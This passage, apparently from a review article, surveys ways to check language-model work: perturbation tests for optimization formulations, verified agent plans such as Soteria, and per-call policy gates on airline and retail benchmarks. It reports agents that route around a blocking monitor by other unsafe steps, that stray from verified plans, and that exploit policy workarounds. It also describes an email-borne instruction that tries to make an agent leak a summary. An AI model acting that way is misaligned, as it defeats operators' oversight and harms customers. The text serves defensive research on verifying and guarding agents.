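Unlike the direction test, Lian and colleagues' earlier tester requires the optimum to change when an input changes. It multiplies a capacity by 0.001 or a demand by 100, and warns that a constraint is probably missing if the optimum changes by less than 5%. This would catch the omitted trip limit without a declared formulation. Cutting the limit from 30 trips to 0.03 should leave the problem with no solution, but the faulty formulation would still return $200.

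The tester also raises false alarms when a resource is plentiful. If the firm has fuel for 100,000 trips, cutting the supply to a thousandth leaves enough for 100. The plan needs only 20, so its cost doesn't change, and the tester wrongly reports that the fuel constraint is missing. Li and Hai prove that every positive threshold causes false alarms for some correct formulations, while a threshold of zero never flags anything.

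To measure the difference, they used 326 correct formulations from *NL4OPT*, a collection of short word problems with annotated solutions. Their battery flagged none of them (the 95% confidence interval runs up to 1.2%). Their own implementation of the threshold tester flagged 54.9%. They then planted single errors to produce 6,947 altered formulations. The table gives the share that each method flagged for eight of the eleven kinds of error:

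| Planted error | Battery, with declared formulation | Battery, without one | Threshold tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint reversed | 73.3% | 49.6% | 63.6% |
| Constraint omitted | 42.9% | 0.0% | 86.8% |
| Two limits or requirements swapped | 41.4% | 16.5% | 62.9% |
| Term missing from the objective | 44.2% | 19.9% | 89.8% |
| Minimize and maximize confused | 100.0% | 100.0% | 56.4% |
| One number multiplied by ten | 38.8% | 38.5% | 78.4% |
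| Whole objective doubled | 0.0% | 0.0% | 54.9% |
| Redundant constraint added | 0.0% | 0.0% | 54.9% |

The battery caught 56.1% of the core errors, which are the first five rows. It needs a declared formulation to reach that rate, and a firm asking a language model for help normally doesn't have one. Without one, the battery catches about 29% of the same errors, and much of that comes from confused goals, which the checker can find without solving anything.

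The threshold tester caught a larger share of most types of error, but its warnings are weak evidence of an error because it also flagged more than half of all correct formulations. It flagged formulations with a confused goal only slightly more often than correct ones.

The battery can catch five kinds of error only under particular conditions, which explains many of its misses. It detected 70.0% of these errors when the checker could confirm the conditions and 23.5% otherwise. It caught all 270 omitted constraints to which the crush test applied.

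The battery also caught errors that checking only the optimal value would miss. Of 5,545 formulations with errors that the battery can in theory detect, 1,321 still produced the correct optimum, and the battery flagged 40.4% of those. *RobustOPT* (2026) describes a real case in which a program written by a language model returned the correct optimum of −12.60 but disagreed with the original formulation on 54 of 205 other decisions, including some that the program accepted and the original ruled out. When the researchers altered each of 256 formulations once, comparing optimal values exposed only 136 of the changes. Testing several decisions exposed many of the others, but this method requires a correct formulation for comparison.

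A full audit of an NL4OPT formulation took about 25 solver calls and 0.014 seconds. The test problems are short and have one planted error each, so the detection rates may not hold for the mistakes language models make in long industrial projects.

Li and Hai tested only ReLoop's detector, whereas Lian and colleagues designed it to guide repairs, with safeguards against false alarms. ReLoop undoes any repair that breaks the program or moves the optimum by more than 4%. On *MAMO ComplexLP*, another set of word problems, adding the perturbation tests raised Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy from 75.4% to 79.8%, correcting 11 answers and spoiling 2. A noisy detector can therefore be useful when false alarms do little harm. However, the 4% rule can also undo correct repairs, because restoring a missing constraint can change the optimum by more than that.

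In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the perturbation test produced a verdict for only 803 of 18,204 outputs. It flagged 324 pairs in which the code contradicted the written mathematics and 369 in which the two matched. Some of the 369 warnings may have been justified, because code and mathematics that match can both misrepresent the original problem.

### What the tests cannot see

Li and Hai prove that three kinds of change can escape the battery, and they differ in how much harm they do.

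The first is *uniform rescaling of the objective*. If a formulation counts cents instead of dollars, every cost is 100 times larger, but the plans rank in the same order and the firm still makes 20 trips. Li and Hai call this harmless because it can't change any decision. That is true of the choice of plan, but a manager who copied the total into a budget without noticing the unit would get the budget wrong.

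The checker also can't detect *constraints that never bind*, which are those that never restrict the best plan in any test. If a language model invents a rule that the firm may make at most 5,000 trips, and no test calls for more than that, the formulation behaves exactly like the correct one. Although the checker deliberately tries extreme values, the extra rule could still exclude a good plan outside the tested range.

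*Unit errors in a single number* can do real damage. Suppose the formulation says that a van carries 100 parcels per trip instead of 10. The solver recommends two trips for $20, which leaves 180 parcels in the warehouse. The cost still rises with the number of parcels, falls to zero when there are none, and doesn't rise when the trip limit does. Changing one number at a time can't expose the error, because the formulation behaves like a correct one for a larger van. The exchange test can expose it, but only if another activity plays the same role. In the experiment, the battery caught 38.8% of such errors. A rough check by hand, comparing the planned trips with the capacity of a real van, would catch this one.

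A fourth gap is that the tests miss omitted constraints when nobody has a declared formulation. The crush test can't run without one, and the remaining tests caught none of the omissions. The software rejects any formulation that leaves a listed quantity unused, which would catch a missing trip limit but not a missing rule that has no number of its own. In one of Li and Hai's examples, a bakery chain chooses which of three depots to operate, and the correct plan costs $2,760 a week. When they swapped one depot's capacity with one store's requirement, the tests identified both numbers. When they instead deleted the rule linking the same depot's shipments to whether it was open, the cost fell to $2,150 and no test failed. According to the paper, checking the result of running the program catches this error, but that requires knowing the correct cost.

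### Why the battery did not beat a vote

Li and Hai also tried the battery on formulations that language models had written from scratch. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, proposed eight candidates for each problem after a first pass in which it extracted and labelled the quantities. On NL4OPT, the battery flagged 155 of the 562 candidates whose optimum was correct. A language model and human reviewers examined all 155 flags:

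- in 5 cases, the flag identified a real fault;
- in 31, the formulation was wrong in some other way;
- in 119, the formulation was faithful to the text and the extraction step had mislabelled a quantity.

The theorem still holds because each flag correctly marks a conflict between the formulation and the labels, but those 119 flags are false alarms for the person reading them.

Many of these labels also conflicted with where the formulation had used the number. Li and Hai therefore built a *gated* version of the battery, which skips the direction and curvature tests for a slot when its label and position disagree. It also matches activities more carefully in the exchange test. These changes reduced the number of flagged candidates with correct optima from 155 to 13, but the share of wrong candidates caught also fell, from 27.6% to 15.9%.

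Li and Hai used the battery to choose among candidates by discarding those it flagged and taking a majority vote among the rest. IndustryOR, in the last row, is a set of problems from industry.

| Accuracy of the selected answer | Majority vote | Battery, then vote | Gated battery, then vote | Threshold tester, then vote | Best possible choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NL4OPT | 39.3% | 36.4% | 41.0% | 37.7% | 50.6% |
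| MAMO EasyLP | 43.6% | 42.4% | 42.2% | 29.8% | 56.7% |
| MAMO ComplexLP | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 10.9% | 14.1% |
| IndustryOR | 6.8% | 3.4% | 5.7% | 4.5% | 9.1% |

Neither version of the battery differed significantly from a plain vote on any benchmark. The threshold tester did significantly worse than the vote on MAMO EasyLP, where it missed 99 problems that the vote got right and solved only 10 that the vote missed.

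The battery's low detection rate helps explain why it didn't do better. Most wrong candidates pass and still count in the vote, and passing doesn't show which of the remaining candidates is best. Removing a wrong candidate changes the outcome only if it belonged to the winning group and the right answer was close behind. There was even less to gain with DeepSeek-V4-flash as the generator. On NL4OPT, the vote alone and both versions of the battery reached 83.2%, while a perfect selector would have reached 87.7%.

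### Using it as an auditor

Unlike a selector, an auditor has only one formulation and must decide whether someone should review it before the firm relies on it. Voting can't help with a single formulation, and a split vote doesn't show where the error is. A failed test shows which number was changed, how it was changed and what forbidden response followed. In the parcel example, it would show that raising the trip limit from 30 to 40 increased the cost from $300 to $400. An engineer can reproduce that with two solver calls and go straight to the faulty constraint.

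Li and Hai estimated that, across the four benchmarks with Qwen's candidates, reviewing every flag costs less than not screening if using a wrong formulation costs more than 1.41 times as much as reviewing a flag. In most businesses, a wrong delivery plan costs far more than that. The results with DeepSeek's candidates varied by benchmark. On MAMO ComplexLP, the battery flagged 17 formulations, all with wrong answers. On NL4OPT, where most answers were right, the ungated version mostly flagged extraction errors, while the gated version flagged only one candidate.

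The battery is less sensitive than a language model judge, but it raised fewer false alarms. On a panel of 132 planted errors and 60 correct formulations, the battery caught 47.7% of the errors and flagged none of the correct formulations. DeepSeek-V4-flash, used as a judge that voted over five of its own verdicts, caught 93.2% of the errors but also flagged 11.7% of the correct formulations, often for allowing fractions where the reference allowed them too. Li and Hai suggest acting on the battery's flags first and treating the judge's remaining objections as advice. After they excluded the two kinds of planted error that the battery can never detect, it found only one error that the judge had missed. The battery was mainly useful for proving 62 of the errors that the judge had correctly flagged, so a reviewer would not have to take those on trust.

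## Verifying a whole plan before it runs

An engineer can test an optimization model by solving it, because that changes nothing outside the computer, but an agent can't test a cancellation by carrying it out. Suppose a passenger asks an airline's agent to cancel her booking and buy a different ticket with two travel certificates, but the airline accepts only one certificate per booking. A checker that looks at one call at a time would approve the cancellation and then block the purchase, leaving her without a flight. If the checker examines the whole plan first, it can reject the plan while she still has her old ticket.

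### The LLM-Modulo loop

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, described a general way to pair a language model with plan checkers, which they call critics:

1. The model reads the problem and proposes a plan.
2. A bank of critics tests the plan. Hard critics test correctness, such as whether each action is possible when its turn comes. Soft critics assess matters such as style, and may themselves be language models.
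3. A controller collects the objections and adds them to the next prompt. The feedback may say only that the plan failed, or it may list one error or all of them.
4. The loop ends when every hard critic accepts a plan or the attempts run out.

For formal planning problems, the hard critic can be VAL, a program that checks a plan against a description of the available actions written in PDDL, the standard language of planning research.

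The loop returns only plans that the hard critics have accepted, so if their acceptance is sound, the loop's is too, however weak the model is. The model determines how often the loop returns anything, because the critics can't accept a plan that the model hasn't proposed. In 2023 experiments that Kambhampati and colleagues cite, the loop with VAL as the critic solved 82% of Blocksworld problems within 15 rounds and 70% of problems in Logistics, another standard planning domain. Disguising the Blocksworld problems by renaming their actions and objects cut the success rate to about 10%. The renaming didn't affect VAL's checks, but the model seldom proposed a valid plan.

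In *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (2024), Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues tried the loop on scheduling problems stated in ordinary language. With up to ten rounds, GPT-4o's success rose from 3.4% to 40.0% on trips through several cities, and from 8.3% to 23.9% on detailed travel itineraries. The critics were the benchmarks' own checking code, so the model got feedback from the same code that graded it. A travel agency would have to write its own critics, and might leave something out. In one of the four tests, the goal was to meet as many friends as possible in a day, but the critic checked only whether each planned meeting was feasible, so a schedule with a single feasible meeting would pass.

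### What reasoning models changed

*Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) tested o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. Without a checker, o1-preview solved 97.8% of the standard Blocksworld problems, which involve three to five blocks, compared with 62.6% for the best earlier model tested. On 110 larger problems that needed at least 20 steps, o1-preview solved only about 24%. Putting it in a loop with a sound checker raised that to 98.2% within seven rounds. The loop was much more productive with o1-preview than with weaker models, though it raised the cost of running the whole set from $52 to $139.

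Valmeekam and colleagues also gave o1-preview 100 Blocksworld problems with impossible goals. It identified 27 as impossible and wrote a full plan for 54. A sound checker would reject all 54 plans, but the loop would run out of attempts without proving that no plan exists.

The claim that language models can't plan is out of date. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, report that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 newly generated tasks, against 234 for the best conventional planning program. Some of the Blocksworld tasks had hundreds of blocks. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash, without a planner's help, averaged about 97% on four sets of problems from PlanBench, the older benchmark used to test o1-preview. Plans still need checking. Corrêa and colleagues ran every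 plan through VAL, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had no valid plan for 115 of the tasks. Some of the valid plans had more than 200 steps, too many for a person to check reliably by reading.

### Contracts and verification conditions

VAL works on problems with a complete formal description, but an airline's agent has to follow a written policy and doesn't know what the booking system will return. Soteria, He and colleagues' system, handles this by describing each tool with a *contract*. The *precondition* states what must be true of the inputs before a call, and the *postcondition* states what the tool guarantees about the result. A payment tool's contract might require a positive amount and a valid payment method, and guarantee a confirmation number.

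The model writes its plan in a small programming language, producing a flowchart without loops. Each step makes at most one tool call, and conditions called *guards* determine which branch comes next. Soteria then works through the flowchart and records what must be true at each point, adding the postcondition of every tool call and the guard of every branch. It uses this record to generate *verification conditions*, logical statements that must hold for all possible values. Dafny, an automated program verifier, tries to prove them.

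As an illustration, take an invented plan with three tool calls:

1. r = look_up(booking)
2. h = hours_since(r.purchase_time)
3. If h ≤ 24, refund(booking, r.price). If h > 24, decline.

The look-up tool guarantees only that r.price ≥ 0, because a ticket bought with loyalty points may have a price of zero. The second tool guarantees that h ≥ 0. The refund tool requires an amount greater than zero, but the plan does not account for this precondition.

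Soteria first checks *contract satisfaction*. If Σ is everything known at some point in the plan, g is the guard and P is the precondition of the next call, the verifier must prove that Σ and g together imply P. For the refund call, the condition is:

(r.price ≥ 0 and h ≥ 0 and h ≤ 24) ⇒ r.price > 0

This fails when the price is zero. Testing the plan on a few $240 tickets would not have revealed the problem. Soteria rejects the plan and sends the model a diagnosis. If the model then changes the guard on the refund to "h ≤ 24 and r.price > 0", the condition holds because its conclusion, r.price > 0, is now one of its assumptions.

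The repaired plan fails the second check, *progress*, which ensures that the agent can't get stuck. Every step must be reachable for some values, and at every branch the known facts must imply that at least one guard is true. A free ticket bought an hour ago satisfies neither "h ≤ 24 and r.price > 0" nor "h > 24". Changing the second guard to "otherwise" covers this case.

The third check is *policy compliance*, which covers rules that involve several calls. He and colleagues illustrate it with a faulty plan that looks up a reservation and cancels it if the customer booked it within the last 24 hours. The airline also requires the agent to confirm, before cancelling, that the passenger hasn't flown any part of the trip. The verifier keeps a log of the calls on each path through the plan, with their order, inputs and results. At every end point, it must prove that each cancellation in the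 log follows a check confirming that no part of the same reservation has been flown. The log contains no such check, so the proof fails and the diagnosis identifies the violated rule. Since the flowchart has no loops, the proof can cover every path, including those that customers rarely trigger.

The verifier also tracks which tool results contributed to each value, so a rule can require a refund amount to come from the reservation record. This would exclude a number that the model generated itself, such as the $420 credit in the earlier refund example. A plan that doubled the recorded price would still pass, because the amount depends on the record. He and colleagues present the rule as an illustration and didn't test it.

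Long plans are harder for a model to get right, so Soteria stores standard procedures such as cancellation as *sub-plans* with their own contracts. Soteria verifies each sub-plan separately, and a larger plan can then call it like a tool. With GPT-5.4-mini on airline tasks, 65 of 68 plans passed verification when the model could use sub-plans, compared with 38 of 60 when it had to write everything out.

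### Soteria's results

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks: 50 airline and 114 retail tasks from τ²-bench, and 43 from Toolathlon, a set of long computer tasks. A τ²-bench task requires the agent either to refuse a request or to make the right changes to a database, as *PolicyGuide* (2026) explains. Four models each tried every task once, with up to eight attempts to repair a plan. Soteria was compared with four baselines. In the first, the model simply had the policy in its prompt. NeMo Guardrails used the same model to judge each proposed call. AgentSpec and Agent Behavioral Contracts checked calls against formal rules as the agent worked.

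The table gives the share of tasks each model completed without breaking any of the formal rules. The baseline is whichever of the four did best.

| Model | Airline: baseline | Airline: Soteria | Retail: baseline | Retail: Soteria | Toolathlon: baseline | Toolathlon: Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0% | 60.0% | 20.2% | 35.1% | 2.3% | 11.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0% | 62.0% | 38.6% | 45.6% | 2.3% | 16.3% |
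| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0% | 70.0% | 31.6% | 56.1% | 4.7% | 9.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0% | 88.0% | 46.5% | 90.4% | 11.6% | 18.6% |

Soteria broke no rules with any model. This was guaranteed if the software worked, because the researchers counted violations with the same formulas that Soteria's runtime monitor enforces. Those formulas also lower the baselines' scores. On Toolathlon, for instance, an agent could lose credit for a finished task if it skipped the required step of reading each file back after writing it.

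Soteria compares less favorably when completed tasks are counted regardless of violations. Opus with Soteria still led by a wide margin, at 90.4% to 53.5% on the retail tasks and 88.0% to 70.0% on the airline tasks. GPT-5.4-mini completed 60.0% of the airline tasks with either Soteria or AgentSpec. On Toolathlon, completion was lower with Soteria than with the best baseline, at 18.6% versus 30.2% for Opus and 9.3% versus 20.9% for Haiku.

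Much of the improvement on retail came from getting the model to act. Without a guardrail, Opus made the expected change in only 57% of the tasks that required one, and it often transferred the customer to a person after finding everything it needed. With a plan that named the next action, it always made the change. The baseline may understate Opus's ability, since Vellum, an AI software company, lists a score of 91.9% for it on the retail tasks. The settings probably differ, because He and colleagues set the models' reasoning effort to low.

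An ablation on the airline tasks suggests that the proofs contributed little by themselves. With an unverified plan and no monitor, GPT-5.4-mini succeeded on 44% of tasks and Gemini 3 Flash on 32%. Verifying the plan raised GPT-5.4-mini to 46% and left Gemini 3 Flash unchanged. Adding sub-plans raised the two models to 50% and 38%, and adding the monitor raised them to 60% and 62%. Each task accounts for two percentage points, so the smaller gains could be noise. The researchers didn't test the monitor with an unverified plan, which would have shown how much proving a plan correct adds beyond having a plan.

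They also repeated the airline test five times with GPT-5.4-mini, allowing three repair attempts instead of eight. Soteria averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. AgentSpec still broke 4.4 rules per run on average.

Planning makes conversations more expensive because Soteria writes a new plan each time the customer replies. The average cost of an airline task rose from about 3 to 13 cents with GPT-5.4-mini, and from 32 to 80 cents with Opus. Toolathlon tasks need only one plan, which can prevent wasted steps. The cost per task with Opus fell from 97 to 43 cents, although the agent also completed fewer tasks.

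### What the proof leaves open

A plan can pass all three checks without doing what the customer wants. For example, a plan that declines every request can pass them, because it makes no forbidden call and always reaches an end point.

The proof also assumes that the tools behave as their contracts specify. If the cancellation tool returns a reservation that is still active, its postcondition is false and the rest of the proof no longer applies. Soteria checks each result against the postcondition and stops if they disagree, but by then the call has already run. A tool can also satisfy its contract while doing something the contract doesn't mention.

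Some steps in a plan require a language model's judgment, such as choosing a suitable flight from a list. *Lean4Agent* (2026), which verifies agent workflows in a similar way, explicitly assumes that such steps can satisfy their postconditions. Soteria tests the result when the step runs and halts if repeated attempts fail. The test can confirm that the chosen flight has enough seats, but not that the passenger would like it.

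A weak postcondition can let a harmful plan through. Meijer (2025), in *Guardians of the Agents*, gives the example of a user who asks an agent to delete foo.txt and bar.txt. If the goal requires only that these two files be gone, a plan that deletes every text file satisfies it. The goal must also require that all other files remain. Programmers call this requirement a *frame condition*, and people rarely state it because it seems obvious.

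The verifier also can't detect mistakes in how someone wrote down the policy. The airline in τ²-bench pays $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one. Soteria's published formula accepts either amount in either case, so four passengers on a delayed flight could receive $400 instead of $200. The rules can also miss a workaround that combines several permitted steps. In one test, an unguarded agent upgraded a reservation to business class because the airline lets customers cancel business tickets. Soteria's developers say the policy doesn't permit this, but their formulas would allow it if the agent both confirmed that nobody had flown and looked up the reservation again after the upgrade.

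An agent can still depart from a verified plan. In the ablation, agents with verified plans and sub-plans but no monitor broke 12 rules with GPT-5.4-mini and 22 with Gemini. Some of those plans may have been only partly verified, and the agents could depart from the rest. The monitor prevents these violations, much like the per-call gates in the next section.

A monitor without a plan can block a bad step but can't offer a good one. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, describes an experiment in which a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. When Soteria's monitor blocks a call, the agent can return to the remaining steps of its plan. A monitor also can't make an agent do something later, such as reading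 a file back after writing it. Before the agent writes anything, a plan check can require every successful path to include that step.

### Planning for an agent that learns as it goes

Checking a plan before execution requires a complete plan, which an agent may not be able to produce because it learns what to do from the results of its actions. For example, a customer may change her mind, or a look-up may reveal that her flight left this morning. Dantas and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, and most of the systems they reviewed that check plans before execution need a finite workflow that someone has specified beforehand.

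Soteria's plans don't have to settle every fact in advance, as long as they include steps for each case. The agent doesn't need to know a ticket's age when it writes the plan, because the plan has one branch for recent purchases and another for older ones. When the customer says something new, Soteria writes and verifies another plan. Each proof covers only what happens up to the next reply, so a sequence of turns may still end badly. If the passenger mentions the second travel certificate only after the agent has cancelled her old booking, the new plan can't restore that booking.

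He and colleagues also offer two ways to use a verified plan. In strict mode, the agent may make only the calls that the plan allows at that point. In guided mode, it may make any call that the monitor accepts. If a customer who is cancelling one reservation also asks about another, guided mode lets the agent look up the second one, while strict mode blocks the look-up because it isn't in the plan.

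The extra freedom is risky because some of what an agent learns may come from an attacker. In another of Meijer's examples, a user asks for a summary of her emails, and one of them contains an instruction to forward the summary to an outside address. An agent that chooses each step after reading the last result may follow that instruction. If it had to fix its steps before opening the mailbox, the email could distort the summary but couldn't add a call that sends it. Guided mode lacks this protection unless the monitor has a rule against sending data outside the company.

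The objection is strongest for open-ended work, such as finding the cause of an unfamiliar software fault, where the agent can't list the possible results in advance. The agent could plan one short stretch at a time, gathering information freely and verifying a plan only before it changes anything. Soteria's results on Toolathlon, the least scripted of its three benchmarks, don't yet show that verified planning helps with such work. Every model completed fewer than one in five Toolathlon tasks.

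## Checking single tool calls before they run

An agent that chooses each step based on the result of the last one can't submit a whole plan for proof, but it can submit each tool call before the call runs. The most important calls to check are *writes*, which change something outside the agent, such as cancelling a booking, sending money or deleting a file. A mistaken look-up usually does no harm, so most of the systems below check only writes.

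### Tools that carry out forbidden calls

Some tools, which Reddy and colleagues call self-enforcing, check a request before acting on it. In the retail tasks of τ²-bench, for example, the cancellation tool checks that the order is still pending and that the reason for cancelling is valid. If either check fails, the tool returns an error and changes nothing, which signals to the agent that it must try something else.

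The airline's cancellation tool is *policy-permissive*, meaning that it cancels any existing reservation and raises no error when the policy forbids it. The rules about who may cancel appear only in a document in the model's prompt, so compliance depends on the model applying every relevant rule before every write. Asking the model to review its own work is unlikely to help, because it receives no error indicating a mistake.

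### A gate in front of the tool

A *gate* is a short piece of ordinary code that runs between the agent's proposal and the tool. It makes no changes, calls no language model and returns one of two answers:

gate(tool name, arguments, database state) → allow or reject

In July 2026, Reddy and colleagues published four gates for the airline tasks. One blocks cancellations that the policy forbids. Another blocks baggage updates that remove bags or charge the wrong price. A third blocks any change to the number of passengers, and the last blocks writes to a record that the agent has not read.

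The airline's policy allows a cancellation only if the passenger has not flown any part of the trip and at least one of these conditions holds: she booked within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, she holds a business ticket, or her insurance covers her reason for cancelling. Suppose a passenger with an uninsured economy ticket says she booked it this morning, but she booked it three days ago. The agent accepts her claim and proposes the cancellation. The gate reads the booking time from the database, finds that no condition holds and rejects the call before the tool runs. The agent receives the reason for the rejection in place of the tool's result, and can then decline the request or look for an alternative.

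One of the benchmark's tasks uses this kind of deception. Agents solved it in all 16 attempts with the gates in place, while no configuration without them solved it more than once in 16. A stronger reminder of the rule would not have helped, because the agent was wrong about the date, not the rule. Code can't check a passenger's reason for cancelling as firmly as it can check a booking time, because the reason comes from the passenger and the booking time is in the database.

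Over all 50 airline tasks, the gates raised gpt-4o-mini's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%. A repeat with new random seeds and three times as many runs gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The share of tasks that the agent solved in all five runs rose more, from 8.0% to 26.0%. On the 26 tasks where a gate rejected at least one call, success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%, while the change on the other 24 was within noise, as expected if the gates caused the improvement.

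Part of the gain may come from the explanation rather than the block, since the agent uses the stated reason to plan its next step. Reddy and colleagues did not test a gate that rejects calls without giving a reason. They also wrote the gates using the same 50 tasks they measured them on, and the repeat runs used different random seeds but not different tasks. The agent doesn't always recover from a rejection. In one task it repeatedly hit the gate without finding a permitted alternative, and it failed all five attempts.

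Stronger models still seem to benefit from the check, though the evidence comes from GPT-5.2, which newer models have since overtaken. A gate rejected a call in 43 of GPT-5.2's 250 runs, and the model's success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%. This result comes from a single set of runs, and the lower bound of the confidence interval is a gain of 0.4 percentage points.

Gates did not help in the retail tasks, where the tools enforce their own rules. Success fell from 62.5% to 57.8% over 64 runs, which is within noise, and most of the drop came from a programming error that made a gate block corrected calls the tool would have accepted. An operator who controls the tool can therefore put the rule inside it instead of using a gate. Gates are useful when the operator can't change the tool, or when the tool serves several businesses with different policies.

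### Compiling a written policy into gates

Someone has to write each gate, and a long policy may need dozens. *NOMOS*, from October 2026, describes a compiler that produces them from the policy document. It works in four passes:

1. Ordinary code splits the policy into clauses.
2. A language model proposes rules for each clause. It does this five times.
3. Ordinary code checks every proposed rule, repairs or rejects the faulty ones, and keeps those that a majority of the five runs produced.
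4. The compiler writes out the surviving rules, each with the sentence it came from.

In the second pass, the model only fills in a form. It chooses a condition from a fixed list that a person has prepared and names the tools the condition applies to. For example, it turned the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" into a rule that blocks the tool for changing flights whenever the reservation is in basic economy. Other rules block a tool until a condition is met, such as the customer's confirmation.

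The third pass is needed because a gate enforces a rule even when the rule is wrong. The retail policy requires the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two look-up tools that perform the authentication. Under that rule, no agent could have completed any retail conversation. The compiler fixed the rule by exempting those two tools.

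The checks found faults in more than a third of the airline candidates:

| Fault in the proposed rule | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| It blocks the tool that would satisfy it | 0 | 4 |
| It demands the customer's confirmation for a mere look-up | 5 | 0 |
| It reads an argument that the tool does not have | 8 | 1 |
| No tool in the system could ever satisfy it | 5 | 0 |
| It applies to all tools and the compiler can't narrow it | 11 | 2 |
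| Repaired or rejected, out of all candidates | 29 of 79 | 7 of 53 |

Most of the remaining candidates were duplicates from the five runs, and the final sets had ten rules for the airline and five for the retailer. To see what the checks contributed, the developers switched them all off for a separate batch of candidates. Eight of the 14 resulting airline rules and three of the five retail rules could never have worked. A larger model made some of the same mistakes, so the checks would still have been needed with a better extractor.

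These checks take little compute because they only compare names. They need the rule, the list of tools with their arguments, and two small tables that record which tools can satisfy each condition and which arguments the condition reads. However, they check each rule separately, so they miss cases where two rules each block the tool that would satisfy the other. The agent can then use neither tool.

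Comparing names also can't reveal that a rule has the wrong meaning. A telephone company's policy requires the agent to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. The compiler produced a rule against sending the request while a bill is overdue, which is the only time the request is proper. The rule passed every check, but the developers caught it by replaying recorded conversations and counting how often each rule would have blocked a call in a conversation that ended well. This one would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests.

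The gate uses only facts from tool results and the customer's own messages. A statement that the customer approved a transfer doesn't count as approval if it comes from an email the agent has read or from the agent itself.

The developers replayed the conversations against separate, hand-written rules, because testing the gate against its own rules would make it look perfect. With Gemma-4-26B as the agent, the share of writes that broke the airline's rules fell from 66.3% without the gate to 2.6% with it. For the retailer, it fell from 30.8% to 6.9%. Under a looser reading of the policy, where a single "yes" from the customer may cover several announced changes, the share fell from 36.8% to 2.6% for the airline and from 13.6% to 5.3% for the retailer.

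A gate could also lower such a rate just by stopping the agent from doing anything. On the airline tasks, the agent made only a third as many writes with the gate (116, down from 353). But it completed more tasks without a violation (47.6%, up from 32.4%), so the airline was better off without most of the missing writes. On the retail tasks, the number of writes barely changed, and ordinary task success went from 52.4% to 50.2%, which is within noise.

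### Rules about the order of calls

The gates so far compare a call with the current state of the database or the conversation. Some rules concern the sequence of calls, including calls that the agent has not made yet. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, published in July, write such rules in temporal logic, a language that adds time to ordinary logic. One of their examples is

G(search → F cite)

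G means "at every point in the run", the arrow means "if … then", and F means "now or at some later point", so the rule requires a citation after every search. The sequence search, read, cite satisfies it. The sequence search, cite, search breaks it because no citation follows the second search. An agent that never searches also satisfies the rule, because the rule applies only when a search occurs. Requiring the agent to search takes a separate rule.

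No gate can enforce this rule while the agent is working, because the agent may still add the citation at any point between the second search and the end of the run. A checker can block a call only if the calls so far break a rule in a way that no later action could repair. "Never issue a refund before looking up the booking" is such a rule, because looking up the booking after the refund doesn't repair the breach. AgentLTL enforces such rules during the run and checks the others when the run is over. The operator learns of any breach of those other rules too late to prevent it, which is one reason to prove properties of a whole plan where a plan exists.

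Each rule also has a weight, and a run's compliance score is the weighted share of rules it satisfied. Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on twelve kinds of procedure with artificial arithmetic tools. In one setting, the program blocked a call that broke a rule and sent the agent a warning, but let the call through if the agent immediately repeated it unchanged. This raised the average scores of five models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which rose from 0.60 to 0.87. Two models that already scored well dropped by 0.01 to 0.05.

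A stricter setting ended the run after repeated violations of the same rule. Three of the seven models had their lowest scores under this setting, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell to 0.53, below its score with no enforcement. A run that stops early can't complete the remaining steps, and in real work it might also leave a transaction half finished, so the response to a violation needs as much thought as the rule.

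Models often answered correctly while breaking the rules. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer 94% of the time but passed only 15% of the checks on the overall order of calls. Some of those violations were probably harmless, because Elkoussy and Perez derived the rules from one reference run per task, so an agent that made two independent calls in the opposite order would have failed the check. A violation hardly matters for arithmetic, but it matters a great deal if the agent skipped or postponed a check for dangerous drug interactions.

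### When nobody has written a rule

Many requests fall under no policy. For example, a user may ask an agent to order the items on a shopping list when the online basket already contains other items. No rule forbids buying the whole basket, but doing so would be a mistake. In *ACCORD*, Jiang, Qian and colleagues (2026) examined 30 failed runs on AppWorld, a benchmark where agents use simulated versions of everyday apps such as email, shopping and payments. In 11 of the runs, the agent acted without information it could have looked up. In another 10, it acted against information it already had.

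Their remedy is a second language model, the *grounding agent*, which reviews every write before it runs. It receives the task, the history of the run and the proposed call. It can point to facts that the first agent overlooked and make read-only calls to find new ones, and then it approves or rejects the write. After a rejection, the first agent receives the evidence, but not the grounding agent's assessment of it, and tries again. On AppWorld's harder "challenge" tasks, this raised the success rate of GPT-5-mini from 42.0% to 62.6%.

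Oh, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Action Verification Through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents*, published in November, object that this method looks for evidence in the wrong direction. The grounding agent checks whether the conditions for a write hold, and its instructions are to approve when in doubt. A wrong action can pass every such check. Their own system, BlackSwan, makes the model look for evidence against the write:

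1. *Expect.* The model states what the write should achieve.
2. *Suspect.* It lists up to five specific ways in which the write could be wrong. It must do so before gathering any new evidence, so that it can't limit itself to doubts that are easy to dismiss.
3. *Test.* It uses earlier observations and new read-only calls to confirm or dismiss each suspicion. It may also defer one that no available evidence can settle.

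If the model confirms any suspicion, the program withholds the write and the model drafts another. Deferred suspicions don't stop a write.

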